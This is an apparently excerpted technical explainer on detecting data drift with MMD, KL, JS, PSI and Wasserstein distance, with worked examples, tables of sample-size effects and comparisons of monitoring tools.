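The difference arises because the Gaussian kernel multiplies together one factor per feature. With 52 features and a squared bandwidth of 26, the factor is 1 if two rows agree on a feature and exp(−1/52), or 0.981, if they differ. The effect of a change in one feature's share on the average similarity is scaled by the gap between these two values, 0.019, while the effect of a change in how two features interact is scaled by the square of that gap, about 0.00036.

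With d yes/no features of this kind, the median rule makes each gap about 1/d. The signal from a change in one feature's share therefore shrinks roughly as 1/d, and the signal from the interaction as 1/d². The chance variation in MMD² shrinks more slowly, as 1/√d. Raising the number of features from 52 to 208 would double the rows needed to detect the change in share, to about 120, and multiply the rows needed to detect the interaction by eight, to about 12,000.

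The search through pairs described in the previous section does far better here. The 52 features form 1,326 pairs, so the corrected χ² threshold is about 23. With 50 rows in each sample, the changed pair would have a χ² of about 64. MMD has the advantage when an analyst doesn't know whether a change involves two features, three or thirty, but covering all of these possibilities leaves it with less power to detect any one of them.

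### What the theorems prove

Simulations had given conflicting answers on whether MMD loses power as dimension grows, and Reddi and colleagues traced the conflict to how the simulated shift changed as features were added. Power hardly falls if the mean moves by one unit in every feature, because each added feature brings new evidence of the shift, but it falls fast if the mean moves in only one feature however many there are.

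They call a comparison "fair" if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions stays constant as features are added, because this divergence limits how well any test can tell them apart. A mean shift confined to one feature meets this criterion. In simulations with normal data and such a shift, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

They also calculated how fast MMD² shrinks as the number of features d grows. If the features are normal with variance 1 and the mean of one moves by one unit, the median rule gives MMD² of about 1/(e(d + 2)), which is 0.031 for 10 features and 0.00037 for 1,000. (Their kernel omits the 2 in front of γ².) If one feature changes in variance instead, MMD² shrinks as 1/d², the same rate as for the interaction. Reddi and colleagues argue that this shrinkage makes MMD² harder to tell apart from zero. They accept that its estimation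 error does not depend on dimension, which was a common argument for using MMD in high dimensions.

Chakraborty and Zhang examined what is left of the energy distance when the number of features grows and the sample sizes stay fixed. They showed that it approaches

2τ − τ_X − τ_Y

where τ_X² is twice the total variance of the reference features, τ_Y² is twice the total variance of the current features, and τ² is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the means. This expression is zero whenever the means and the total variances match. If one sensor becomes noisier and another becomes quieter by the same amount of variance, it does not change at all. The approximation is already good at moderate dimensions: in their simulations with 20 to 100 normal features, the ratio of the true energy distance to this expression was between 0.98 and 1.00.

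This happens because distances concentrate. A squared distance is a sum over features, and when the features are only weakly dependent, a long sum stays close to its average. For 52 fair coins, the squared distance between two rows averages 26, with a standard deviation of 3.6, or 14% of the average. For 5,200 coins, it averages 2,600, with a standard deviation of 36, or 1.4%. Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line, so it is almost a sum with one term per feature. The average of such a sum depends only on the distribution of each feature separately, so interactions between features affect the kernel's average only through its slight remaining curvature.

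Zhu and Shao proved that permutation tests using energy distance, or MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, are inconsistent when the marginal distributions match, meaning their power does not approach 1. If the sample sizes grow, but much more slowly than the number of features, power is no higher than the false alarm rate. If the sample sizes stay fixed, some power can remain, but not when the change is confined to a few pairs of features, as in the four-cell example.

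Their simulations used 500 fair-coin features, with 70 rows in one sample and 30 in the other. In one experiment, the features in the second sample formed pairs in which one feature copied the other. In another, they formed triples in which the third feature recorded whether the first two agreed, so no pair of features showed any change. Power fell substantially for the pairs and dropped to the false alarm rate for the triples, which matched the theory.

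Zhu and Shao recommend starting with the city-block version of energy distance when there are many features. It cannot detect interactions between features, but it detects any sizeable total difference between the marginal distributions, including differences in shape. When Zhu and Shao replaced normal features with ones that had the same mean and variance but a different shape, it was the only test whose power rose as more features changed.

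Chakraborty and Zhang propose a distance that keeps some interactions. They divide the features into small groups, measure the distance within each group, add these up and take the square root. In high dimensions, the result still responds to any change in the joint distribution of the features within a group. It would detect the four-cell change if the two features were in the same group. However, someone has to choose the groups, and they leave a method for doing this to future research.

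### When the losses are smaller

The theorems apply to data with far more features than rows. When each feature depends only on nearby features, Zhu and Shao's strongest result requires the product of the two sample sizes to be small compared with the number of features. For two samples of 100 rows each, that product is 10,000, so the result strictly applies only to tables with many times 10,000 columns. The simulations show that the tests have trouble detecting differences in the joint distribution with far fewer columns, but not that they miss these differences entirely.

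Gao and Shao studied the opposite case, in which the number of rows grows faster than the number of features. They proved that an MMD test then detects changes in covariance, and even subtler changes, with power approaching 1. How much faster the rows must grow depends on the change. In one example with equal means and modest differences in variance and covariance, the number of features must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rows. Their test also replaces the permutations with a normal approximation, which greatly reduces computation.

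The theorems also assume weak dependence between features, which real data often violate. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, and many columns of a business table may reflect the size of the same customer. Suppose the 52 columns were 26 copies of each feature in the four-cell example. Squared distances and the squared bandwidth would both be 26 times as large as with two features, so MMD² would again be 0.099. The difficulty of detecting a shift therefore depends more on the number of independent ways in which rows vary than on the number of columns. A change in a minor detail would still be hard to detect if it had little effect on distances.

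Ramdas and colleagues proved that MMD and energy distance detect changes in the mean with the same power as high-dimensional tests designed only to compare means, in the limit of large samples and many features. They also found that the kernel bandwidth does not affect this power as long as it is larger than the median rule's.

### Choosing and combining kernels

A narrower bandwidth can make interactions much easier to detect. In the table with 52 features, reducing the bandwidth to about 0.3 times the median distance cuts the rows needed to detect the interaction from 1,500 to about 170. MMD² rises only from 0.00014 to 0.00020, but its chance variation becomes about six times smaller. Detecting the change in one feature's share takes about 65 rows instead of about 60. These results are consistent with Zhu and Shao, because they tie the squared bandwidth to the number of features.

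*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to bandwidth in a different problem, testing whether two distributions differ by more than a set tolerance. On two-dimensional normal data with 150 rows per sample, MMD had a power of 33% at the median bandwidth, 90% at 0.3 times that bandwidth, 79% at 0.1 times and 4% at twice.

The best bandwidth depends on the change, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Trying several and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false alarm rate, just as testing many features does. Aggregated tests solve this by calibrating all the bandwidths together. The best known, MMDAgg, runs the test at each bandwidth and reports a shift if any of them passes a stricter threshold. It sets that threshold by resampling, so that the overall false alarm rate stays at the chosen level. MMD-FUSE instead combines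 the values from all the bandwidths into one statistic, using a smooth version of the maximum, and calibrates that statistic with permutations. Both are still standard baselines for new tests, as in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026).

Combining kernels often raises power, but the choice of kernels still matters. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) found that using bandwidths of one, two and four times the median could improve power significantly. None of these is narrower than the median, so we don't expect that set to help with the interaction among 52 features. In one simulated setting in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), standard MMD had a power of 10.5% and MMDAgg had 91.0%. A new version of MMD that keeps only its leading components reached 99.9%.

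Another option is to combine kernels over features instead of bandwidths. *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026) computes MMD separately for each block of features and takes the largest value. In its simulations, each of 20 features formed its own block, and the mean of one feature shifted slightly. With strongly correlated features and 200 rows per sample, calibrating the blocks jointly gave a power of 31%, compared with 19% for a Bonferroni correction. The two methods performed similarly when the features were uncorrelated. Single-feature blocks can't reveal interactions between features. Using blocks of two could, but would require a block for every pair.

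### A nearest-neighbour test for text

Henze's nearest-neighbour test, described earlier, counts matches for rows from both samples. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a version that looks only at the reference rows and counts how many of their nearest neighbours are also reference rows. An unusually high count indicates a shift. The expected count and its variance have exact formulas when there is no shift, so the test can run without permutations.

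Zakharov and colleagues first tested ASK-NN on normally distributed data with 2 to 2,500 features and 250 rows per sample. When the mean shifted by a fixed total distance, MMD and Hotelling's test (a classical test for means) had the highest power, and ASK-NN had less. When the variance of every feature increased, ASK-NN had the highest power and MMD came next, while Henze's test lost almost all of its power.

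That loss probably occurs because widely scattered points in high dimensions tend to have their nearest neighbours in the more compact sample. The compact reference rows then have more neighbours from their own sample than expected, the scattered current rows have fewer, and the two effects cancel in Henze's total. ASK-NN avoids this cancellation by counting only the reference rows. But the experiments covered only increases in variance, and didn't include a change in interactions alone. If the current data became more compact instead, the count would probably fall, and a test that looks for high counts could miss the shift.

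The text experiment compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-4, using an embedding of each abstract. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, detected the difference reliably at moderate sample sizes. ASK-NN's false alarm rate could differ from the intended 5% when the test was calibrated with its formula. Calibrating it with permutations instead brought the rate close to 5% and kept its power high.

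They also used the tests to look for hallucinations, which are statements in a language model's answer that the supplied text doesn't support. The two samples were the model's internal vectors for the words of the prompt and for the words of the answer, and the test statistic was the answer's score. Across three datasets and two older models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, the ASK-NN score ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one 54% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For MMD, the range was 53% to 73%. ASK-NN beat MMD in five of the six comparisons, but it never differed from Henze's test by more than three percentage points, and the margins of error were about that size or larger. The vectors for neighbouring words depend on one another, which violates the exchangeability that a permutation test needs, so the scores can rank answers but have no guaranteed false alarm rate.

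## What do KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the population stability index measure?

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and the population stability index (PSI) compare how probable each input is under two distributions. Unrelated features weaken a kernel test because every feature enters the distance between two rows. These three measures use no distances, so adding fifty unrelated columns to the four-cell example does not change their true values. However, those values are difficult to estimate from a sample. Teams often avoid this problem by computing the measures for one feature at a time, but all three then miss changes in how features interact.

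### Three formulas built on one ratio

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the reference distribution and q(x) its probability in the current one. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio q(x)/p(x) and averages it over the current inputs:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

A KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, means that current inputs are on average (by geometric mean) twice as probable under the current distribution as under the reference distribution. The nat is the unit when the divergence is computed with natural logarithms.

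The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose 2% of current payments use a method that never occurs in the reference data, and the other methods keep their relative shares. For the new method, p(x) is zero, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) is infinite and so is KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) is only 0.020, because it averages over the reference payments, none of which use the new method. Ba recommends putting the current distribution first when monitoring, because that direction responds to new kinds of input, while the other responds to the disappearance of old ones.

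The JS divergence compares each distribution with an equal blend of the two:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m(x) = (p(x) + q(x))/2

Swapping the samples does not change the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. Since the blend m is half p and half q, neither p(x)/m(x) nor q(x)/m(x) can exceed 2, so the JS divergence can't exceed ln 2. For the new payment method, it is 0.007.

PSI is the KL divergence summed in both directions:

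PSI = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ln(q(x)/p(x)) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q)

The population stability index is symmetric, like Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it has no upper limit and is infinite whenever an input occurs in only one of the distributions.

### Joint and single-feature values in the four-cell example

In the four-cell example, 90% of current rows fall in cells that are nine times as probable under the current distribution as under the reference, and the other 10% fall in cells that are one-ninth as probable. KL(q‖p) is therefore 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.758 nats. KL(p‖q) has the same value here, so PSI, the sum of the two, is 3.516. The blend used for JS gives each cell a probability of 0.25, so JS is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25), or 0.368 nats.

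| Measure (nats) | Both features together | Either feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.758 | 0 |
| JS | 0.368 | 0 |
| PSI | 3.516 | 0 |

Each feature alone is split 50/50 in both samples, so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. Any other divergence would also be zero, because the distributions are equal. Replacing a KS test with PSI or JS on the same columns therefore can't reveal a change that is only in how the features interact.

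For KL, we can calculate exactly how much of the change each step misses. The KL divergence for two variables equals the divergence for the first plus the average divergence for the second given the first. Maia Polo and colleagues use this rule to separate a shift in the inputs from a shift in the link between inputs and labels. In the four-cell example, the first term is 0. The second is 1.758 because a "yes" on the first feature used to mean a 90% chance of "yes" on the second and now means a 10% chance.

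Combining the single-feature values doesn't recover the missing part. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, which introduces a variant of PSI, suggests squaring the values for all features, adding them and taking the square root. In the four-cell example, the result is still zero.

### How bins change the value

Numerical features usually have to be binned before these formulas can be applied, and the result depends on the bins. Suppose a normally distributed feature has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 0.5. Without bins, PSI would be 0.5², or 0.25. The table gives the values with bins, calculated from the true probabilities to avoid sampling error.

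| Bins | PSI |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0 |
| Two bins, divided at 2 | 0.049 |
| Two bins, divided at 0 | 0.155 |
| Ten bins, each with 10% of the reference data | 0.238 |

By the usual convention, the second row would count as little change and the third as moderate change, though the shift is the same. Merging bins can lower the true value but never raise it, and splitting a bin has the opposite effect. In the four-cell example, looking at only one feature merges 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, and the whole difference cancels.

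With more bins, each bin holds fewer rows and its share varies more by chance, so adding bins doesn't always give a better answer. Tools choose their bins in different ways. Arize's *Data Distribution Visualization*, the documentation of a monitoring service, describes eight central bins, each a third of a standard deviation wide, and two wider bins for the tails. NannyML's *Univariate Drift Detection* describes a tool that normally sets the bins with Doane's formula, which accounts for the data's skewness. Oracle's *mlm_insights.core.metrics.drift_metrics package* uses Sturges' rule by default, which gives about 11 bins for 1,000 rows and 15 for 10,000.

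Tools can also report JS on different scales. NannyML reports its square root, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it ranges from 0 to 1. On that scale, the joint value in the four-cell example is 0.73 instead of 0.368. A threshold copied from one tool to another may therefore be wrong even if both measures are named "Jensen-Shannon".

### Empty bins

PSI is infinite or undefined if a bin is empty in one sample, which can happen often. In one experiment, *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a normal distribution whose mean had moved by up to 2.5 standard deviations. With automatically chosen bins, PSI was finite in only 4 of 1,800 simulations. With four wide bins, it was usually finite, although small samples with large shifts still left some bins empty.

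The remedies can give very different results. Suppose a category that held 10% of the reference data disappears, and the others grow in proportion. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for PSI that skips categories absent from the current sample. With that formula, PSI is 0.011. Giving the empty category a share of 0.0001 instead raises PSI to 0.70.

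According to a proposed correction to the code of Evidently AI, a monitoring tool, the existing code filled empty bins with a fixed share of 0.0001. This could exceed the real shares of very rare categories, so the correction would use a tenth of the smallest non-zero share. The unstable population indicator adds a small constant, which shrinks as the samples grow, to both shares inside the logarithm. Arize removes empty bins at the edges.

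JS needs no such adjustment, because a share of zero adds nothing to its own half of the formula. For the category that disappeared, JS is 0.036. Ba recommends JS as the default when some categories are small.

### Close relatives of chi-square

When the two distributions are close, ln(q/p) is approximately (q − p)/p. Substituting this into the formula for PSI gives

PSI ≈ Σ (q − p)²/p

which is the squared difference divided by the expected share, as in a chi-square test. KL is about half this sum and JS about an eighth. On binned data with a small shift, the three measures and the chi-square statistic therefore carry nearly the same information on different scales.

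In an example from Ba, a bank's chatbot sorts requests into five categories and receives 5,000 in each of two weeks. Balance enquiries rise from 25% to 33% of requests, and three other categories fall slightly. PSI is 0.036, which usually counts as little change. Multiplying PSI by nm/(n + m), as in Yurdakul and Naranjo's calibration, gives about 91, and so does an ordinary chi-square test on the same counts. The 5% threshold for five categories is 9.5, so both methods detect the shift easily.

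PSI makes it easy to see which category changed most, because it is a sum of non-negative terms. Balance enquiries account for about 61% of the total in this example. A chi-square statistic can be broken down in the same way.

The scaled values differ for large shifts. With 100 rows in each sample of the four-cell example, scaled PSI is 176, scaled JS is 147, and chi-square is 128. The difference hardly matters for detection because all three are far above the threshold of 7.8.

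But the scaling factor has to match the design. If the reference sample is so large that its shares are effectively known, nm/(n + m) almost equals m, the size of the current sample. Ba simulated using m when the two samples are equally large. With five categories, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to about 32%.

### What 0.1 and 0.25 mean at different sample sizes

A chi-square variable with r − 1 degrees of freedom has an average of r − 1, so when nothing has changed the average PSI is about

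(r − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a batch of 50 and a very large reference sample, the average PSI is 9/50, or 0.18, even when the distribution has not shifted. This is well above the customary cut-off of 0.1.

Potgieter and colleagues trace the cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, who also coined the name of the index. Lewis treated a value above 0.25 as a sign that the lender might need to rebuild its model. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches for each of several settings to show how often batches of different sizes reach 0.25. The reference distribution was known and spread evenly over the bins. The table shows their results for ten bins, with the average and the 5% threshold from the chi-square formula.

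| Batch size | Average PSI, no shift | 5% threshold | PSI of at least 0.25, no shift | PSI of at least 0.25, true PSI 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

With 50 inputs, almost a quarter of unshifted batches reached a PSI of 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding the model. The chi-square formula predicts 19%, so it is only approximate when the expected count is five inputs per bin. With 500 inputs, a batch with a true PSI of 0.1 almost never reached 0.25, although it would nearly always exceed the calibrated threshold of 0.034.

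In the larger batches, a team that only wants to act on a true PSI above 0.25 would be right to ignore a shift of 0.1. But using the same cut-off for all batch sizes is a problem, because PSI mostly reflects noise in a small batch and the size of the shift in a large one. Potgieter and colleagues propose separating the two by choosing a tolerance, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the shift exceeds it. Their thresholds depend on both the tolerance and the sample size.

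### Why histograms fail with many features

Measuring an interaction change requires computing these divergences on combinations of features. Adding the fifty coin-flip columns from the previous section to the four-cell example gives 2⁵² cells, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. KL computed from the exact probabilities is still 1.758, because the extra columns multiply p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

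Counting rows in cells doesn't detect any of this. With 10,000 rows in each sample, almost certainly no cell contains rows from both samples. The JS estimate is then exactly ln 2, whether or not the first two features have changed. The KL and PSI estimates are infinite, or depend on the number used to fill the empty cells. A permutation test doesn't help, because every shuffle also gives a JS of ln 2.

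### Estimating KL from nearest neighbours

For numerical features, one can estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) without bins by using distances between points. Neighbours are closer where data are dense, so if a current point is much closer to other current points than to reference points, the current distribution is probably denser there.

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse the standard estimator of this kind. For each of m current points, let ε be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other current points, and ν the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n reference points. With d features, the estimate is

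KL(q‖p) ≈ (d/m) Σ ln(ν/ε) + ln(n/(m − 1))

The factor d appears because density is a count divided by a volume, and volume grows as the d-th power of distance. The last term corrects for the different numbers of points available as neighbours.

The eight images from the permutation example show how this works with one feature and k = 1. The current image with brightness 13 is 3 away from its nearest current neighbour and 1 away from its nearest reference neighbour, so its ratio is 1/3. The ratios for 16, 18 and 19 are 1/2, 3 and 4. The four logarithms average 0.17, and adding ln(4/3), which is 0.29, gives an estimate of 0.46 nats.

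With many features, small errors in distance become large errors in the estimate. If the nearest reference point is 10% further away than the nearest current point, the estimated density ratio is about 1.2 with two features but about 117 with fifty. Zhao and Lai prove bounds on the resulting bias. For normally distributed data, their bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d + 2)), where n is the smaller sample size. Halving the bound takes about 4 times as much data with two features, 64 times with ten and 67 million times with fifty.

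Zhao and Lai also show that no estimator can do much better in the worst case over broad classes of distributions. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) similarly warns that KL estimation generally needs a sample size that grows exponentially with dimension. In an experiment on binary images in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026), the nearest-neighbour estimate was reliable with 6 to 15 dimensions but increasingly too low beyond that.

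The method also needs values that rarely repeat. In the four-cell example, most points have an identical neighbour in both samples, so both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined.

### Estimating KL from a classifier

Another approach is to estimate the density ratio directly, without estimating either density. *A New Estimator of Kullback--Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) notes that the alternative, estimating two densities separately and then combining them, is often unstable in moderate or high dimensions.

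Maia Polo and colleagues obtain the ratio from a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being current, the estimate is

q(x)/p(x) ≈ (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

where n and m are the numbers of reference and current inputs in the training data. The average logarithm of this ratio over current inputs that the classifier has not seen estimates KL(q‖p).

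In the four-cell example with samples of equal size, a perfect classifier assigns a 90% probability of being current to a row whose features disagree, so the row's ratio is 9. A row whose features agree has a ratio of 1/9, and the average logarithm is again 1.758. With the fifty extra columns, a classifier that learned to ignore them would produce the same result.

But the classifier has to be able to represent the change. A logistic regression with a weight for each feature but no term for the combination can do no better than predict a probability of 50% for every row. The estimate is then zero, the same as when each feature is compared separately. A flexible classifier can learn the combination, but it needs enough data to find it among the other columns.

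### A ceiling on what a sample can guarantee

Even a perfect classifier couldn't guarantee that a very large KL divergence is real. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) study lower bounds on KL divergence that must hold with high confidence for every possible pair of distributions. They show that such a bound, computed from N samples, can almost never exceed ln N.

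The proof supposes that an analyst knows the current distribution exactly and has N reference rows. Now alter the reference distribution slightly, so that one row in N, on average, comes from the current distribution. No input can then be more than N times as probable under the current distribution as under the altered reference distribution, so KL is at most ln N. But a sample of N rows from the altered distribution has at least a 25% chance of containing no rows from the current distribution, in which case it looks just like a sample from the original reference distribution. A method that guaranteed a KL above ln N for the original would therefore be wrong about the altered distribution more often than its guarantee allows.

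With 10,000 reference rows, the largest KL divergence that can be certified is 9.2 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. High-dimensional shifts can be far larger. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and normally distributed, moving each mean by half a standard deviation would give a KL divergence of 384 nats. Certifying a divergence of 100 nats would require about 10⁴³ rows.

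The limit also affects estimators that train a neural network to maximise a lower bound on KL. A common one, the Donsker-Varadhan bound, subtracts the logarithm of an average of exponentials. McAllester and Stratos point out that extremely rare inputs, which a sample is unlikely to contain, can dominate this average. They also found an error in an earlier proof that such an estimator needs only a moderate amount of data.

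A method can still detect a shift, because detection only requires evidence that KL is above zero. The value of 1.758 in the four-cell example is below the ceiling with as few as six reference rows. Under the theorem, bounds can also exceed the ceiling if they rely on assumptions about the distributions, and so can estimates that come without a guarantee.

### Saturation

JS cannot exceed ln 2, even when we know both distributions exactly. It is close to that limit once the distributions barely overlap, so shifting the data further hardly changes it. The table shows this for a normal feature with a standard deviation of 1.

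| Shift in the mean | KL | PSI | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 18 | 36 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.693 |

As the shift grows from 6 to 10 standard deviations, KL almost triples, while JS rises by less than 1%. A saturated JS still indicates a shift, but a team couldn't use it to tell whether the shift was getting worse or whether a partial repair had helped.

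In high-dimensional data, modest changes in each feature can bring JS divergence close to its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693. For independent normal features with fixed variances, JS depends only on the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 144 features gives a distance of 6 and a JS of 0.689. Doubling every shift would raise JS only to 0.693.

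KL and PSI keep growing in the table because a normal distribution gives every value some probability, however small. If the two samples have no values in common, KL and PSI are infinite and JS is ln 2, however far apart the samples are. Binning doesn't solve this, because none of the three formulas uses the order of the bins or the distance between them. If every customer moves from the 20–29 age band to a band that was empty, each measure gives the same value whether the new band is 30–39 or 80–89.

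## What does Wasserstein distance add, and what does it cost in high dimensions?

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability has moved, which KL, JS and PSI ignore. If every customer moves from the 20–29 age band to the same position in the 30–39 band, the distance is 10 years, and if they all move to the same position in the 80–89 band, it is 60 years. When computed on all features together, it also responds to changes in how they interact, and adding unrelated features does not reduce its true value. But with many features, an accurate estimate can require an impossible amount of data, so monitoring tools usually compute the distance for one feature at a time.

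### The least work needed to turn one distribution into another

NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because you can picture each distribution as a pile of earth and the work as shovelling one pile into the shape of the other.

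A transport plan π(x, y) sets how much probability goes from each point x to each point y. The amounts leaving x must add up to p(x), its reference probability, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to q(y), its current probability. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W₁ = min over π of Σ π(x, y) · ‖x − y‖

The general version, W_p, raises each distance to the power p and takes the p-th root of the minimum. W₂ penalises long moves more heavily than W₁.

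With one numerical feature, the cheapest plan for W₁ keeps the values in order, so there is no need to search for it. The distance is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the same two curves. For samples of equal size, the area is the average difference between matching values after both samples are sorted. For the eight images in the permutation example, the differences are 2, 4, 4 and 4, so W₁ is 3.5. The p-value is 0.11, the same as for the difference in means.

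The difference in means is also 3.5, because every sorted value rose. When some rise and others fall, the changes cancel in the mean but not in W₁. If two customers who used to spend $10 and $20 now spend $5 and $25, the mean is still $15, but W₁ is $5.

Wasserstein distance keeps growing after JS has levelled off. When the shift in a normal feature's mean grows from 6 to 10 standard deviations, W₁ also rises from 6 to 10, while JS hardly changes. A team can therefore use Wasserstein distance to tell whether a large shift is getting worse. The version described in Superwise's *Drift metrics*, the documentation of a monitoring service, can't show this once two distributions stop overlapping, because it then equals 100 however far apart they are.

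The drawback is sensitivity to outliers, as NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* notes. Suppose two samples of 10,000 salaries are identical except that someone typed $500 million instead of $50,000 in one row. W₁ is then about $50,000, while the KS statistic is only 0.0001.

### Units and scaling

W₁ has the units of the feature, so a distance of 3 grams and a distance of 3 years aren't comparable. Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022) recommends dividing the distance by the feature's standard deviation. The result is the average number of standard deviations each value would have to move. According to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, the company's tool uses this scaled distance by default for numerical columns with more than 1,000 rows and reports drift at 0.1 or above.

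Scaled distances still depend on sample size. For two samples of n values each from the same normal distribution, the average distance is about 1.8/√n standard deviations. That is 0.06 for 1,000 rows but 0.18 for 100, so a threshold of 0.1 would give frequent false alarms in small samples.

Outliers also inflate the standard deviation. The single $500 million salary would raise it to about $5 million, so adding $10,000 to everyone's salary would produce a scaled distance of only 0.002.

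DataEval instead divides the distance between training and current data by the distance between training and validation data. It reports drift if this ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature. The ratio is easy to interpret only if the validation and current samples are the same size. The documentation's example has 200 training rows, 100 validation rows, 50 test rows and 64 features. With those sizes, an unshifted test sample would on average lie about 29% further from the training data than the validation sample does, because it is smaller. Some of the 64 ratios would almost certainly exceed 1.4 by chance.

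Scaling matters even more for the joint distance, which combines all the features in ‖x − y‖. Suppose a table records age in years and income in dollars, with a standard deviation of $20,000 for income. With 1,000 rows in each sample, chance alone produces an income distance of about 1,150, while making everyone ten years older would change the joint distance by at most 10. Dividing each column by its standard deviation in the reference data keeps income from dominating the distance, but it gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an important one.

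### One feature at a time, or all together

In the four-cell example, the Wasserstein distance is 0 for each feature alone but 0.8 for the two features jointly. The optimal transport plan moves a probability of 0.4 from 00 to 01 and 0.4 from 11 to 10, each over a distance of 1, so 80% of the rows must change one answer.

The tools from NannyML, Evidently AI and DataEval apply the one-feature formula to each column separately, so they miss this change just as a KS test does. Embeddings don't solve the problem if the tool still treats each value separately, as DataEval does and one option in older versions of Evidently did. That option reported drift when more than 20% of the embedding's values had a distance above 0.1, according to Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift parameters*. A change only in how the values depend on one another would not affect that percentage.

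### How much data the joint distance needs

Adding fifty unrelated coin-flip columns to the four-cell example leaves the joint Wasserstein distance at 0.8, because the optimal transport plan leaves those columns unchanged, whereas MMD² fell almost to zero. But Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate. The plain estimate uses the optimal plan between the two samples, and in a sample of 10,000 rows almost no row has an exact match. A reference row typically differs from its nearest current row in 12 or 13 of the 52 columns, a distance of about 3.5, so the estimate is at least about 3.5 even without a shift. The interaction change raises this nearest-row distance by only about 0.05.

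*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) shows that with n rows and d features, where d is at least 3, the error of the plain W₁ estimate can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error with 50 features takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much data. With one feature, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much data.

To see where this rate comes from, suppose the true distribution is uniform over a cube with sides of length 1. If we divide the cube into 2n equal small cubes, each has sides of length (2n)^(−1/d). A sample of n rows can occupy at most n of them, so at least half are empty, and the probability in the empty cubes has to move to a sampled row. For 10,000 rows in 50 dimensions, the sides of the small cubes would be 82% as long as those of the whole cube. For a million rows, they would still be 75% as long.

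These rates have exceptions. If the two distributions are well separated, the error of W₂ shrinks as n^(−2/d), so halving it in 50 dimensions takes about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much data. *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* (2019) shows that smooth distributions allow faster rates if the estimator uses the smoothness.

A low intrinsic dimension, meaning that rows vary in few independent ways, helps more. As with kernel tests, the intrinsic dimension matters more than the number of columns. If the rows lie close to a five-dimensional surface, the sample has to fill gaps in only five dimensions, so the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/5). Halving the error then takes about 32 times as much data, however many columns the table has.

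The data may also vary in many ways while the shift affects only a few of them. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that an estimator can avoid the high-dimensional rate if the two distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. But they conjecture that no computationally efficient estimator can do this, because it would have to find the subspace. They also show that without such structure, the plain estimate is close to the best possible.

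A permutation test can still control false alarms, because the shuffled samples have the same estimation error, but it may miss real shifts. *Statistical optimal transport* concludes that a test based on the plain distance needs a sample size exponential in the dimension to have reasonable power. That is a worst-case result over all differences between distributions, and particular shifts can be much easier to detect.

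### The cost of computing it

For one feature, computing W₁ only requires sorting. For m features and N rows in each sample, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih et al., 2025) gives the time for an exact calculation as proportional to N³ + mN². With 10,000 rows in each sample, that is about 10¹² steps, and a permutation test repeats the calculation for every shuffle.

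Tan and colleagues at American Express compared methods limited to about 100 million steps each. With 100 features and 100 shuffles, the Wasserstein test could use only 76 rows in the current sample, compared with 100 for MMD and 87,900 for KS tests on separate features.

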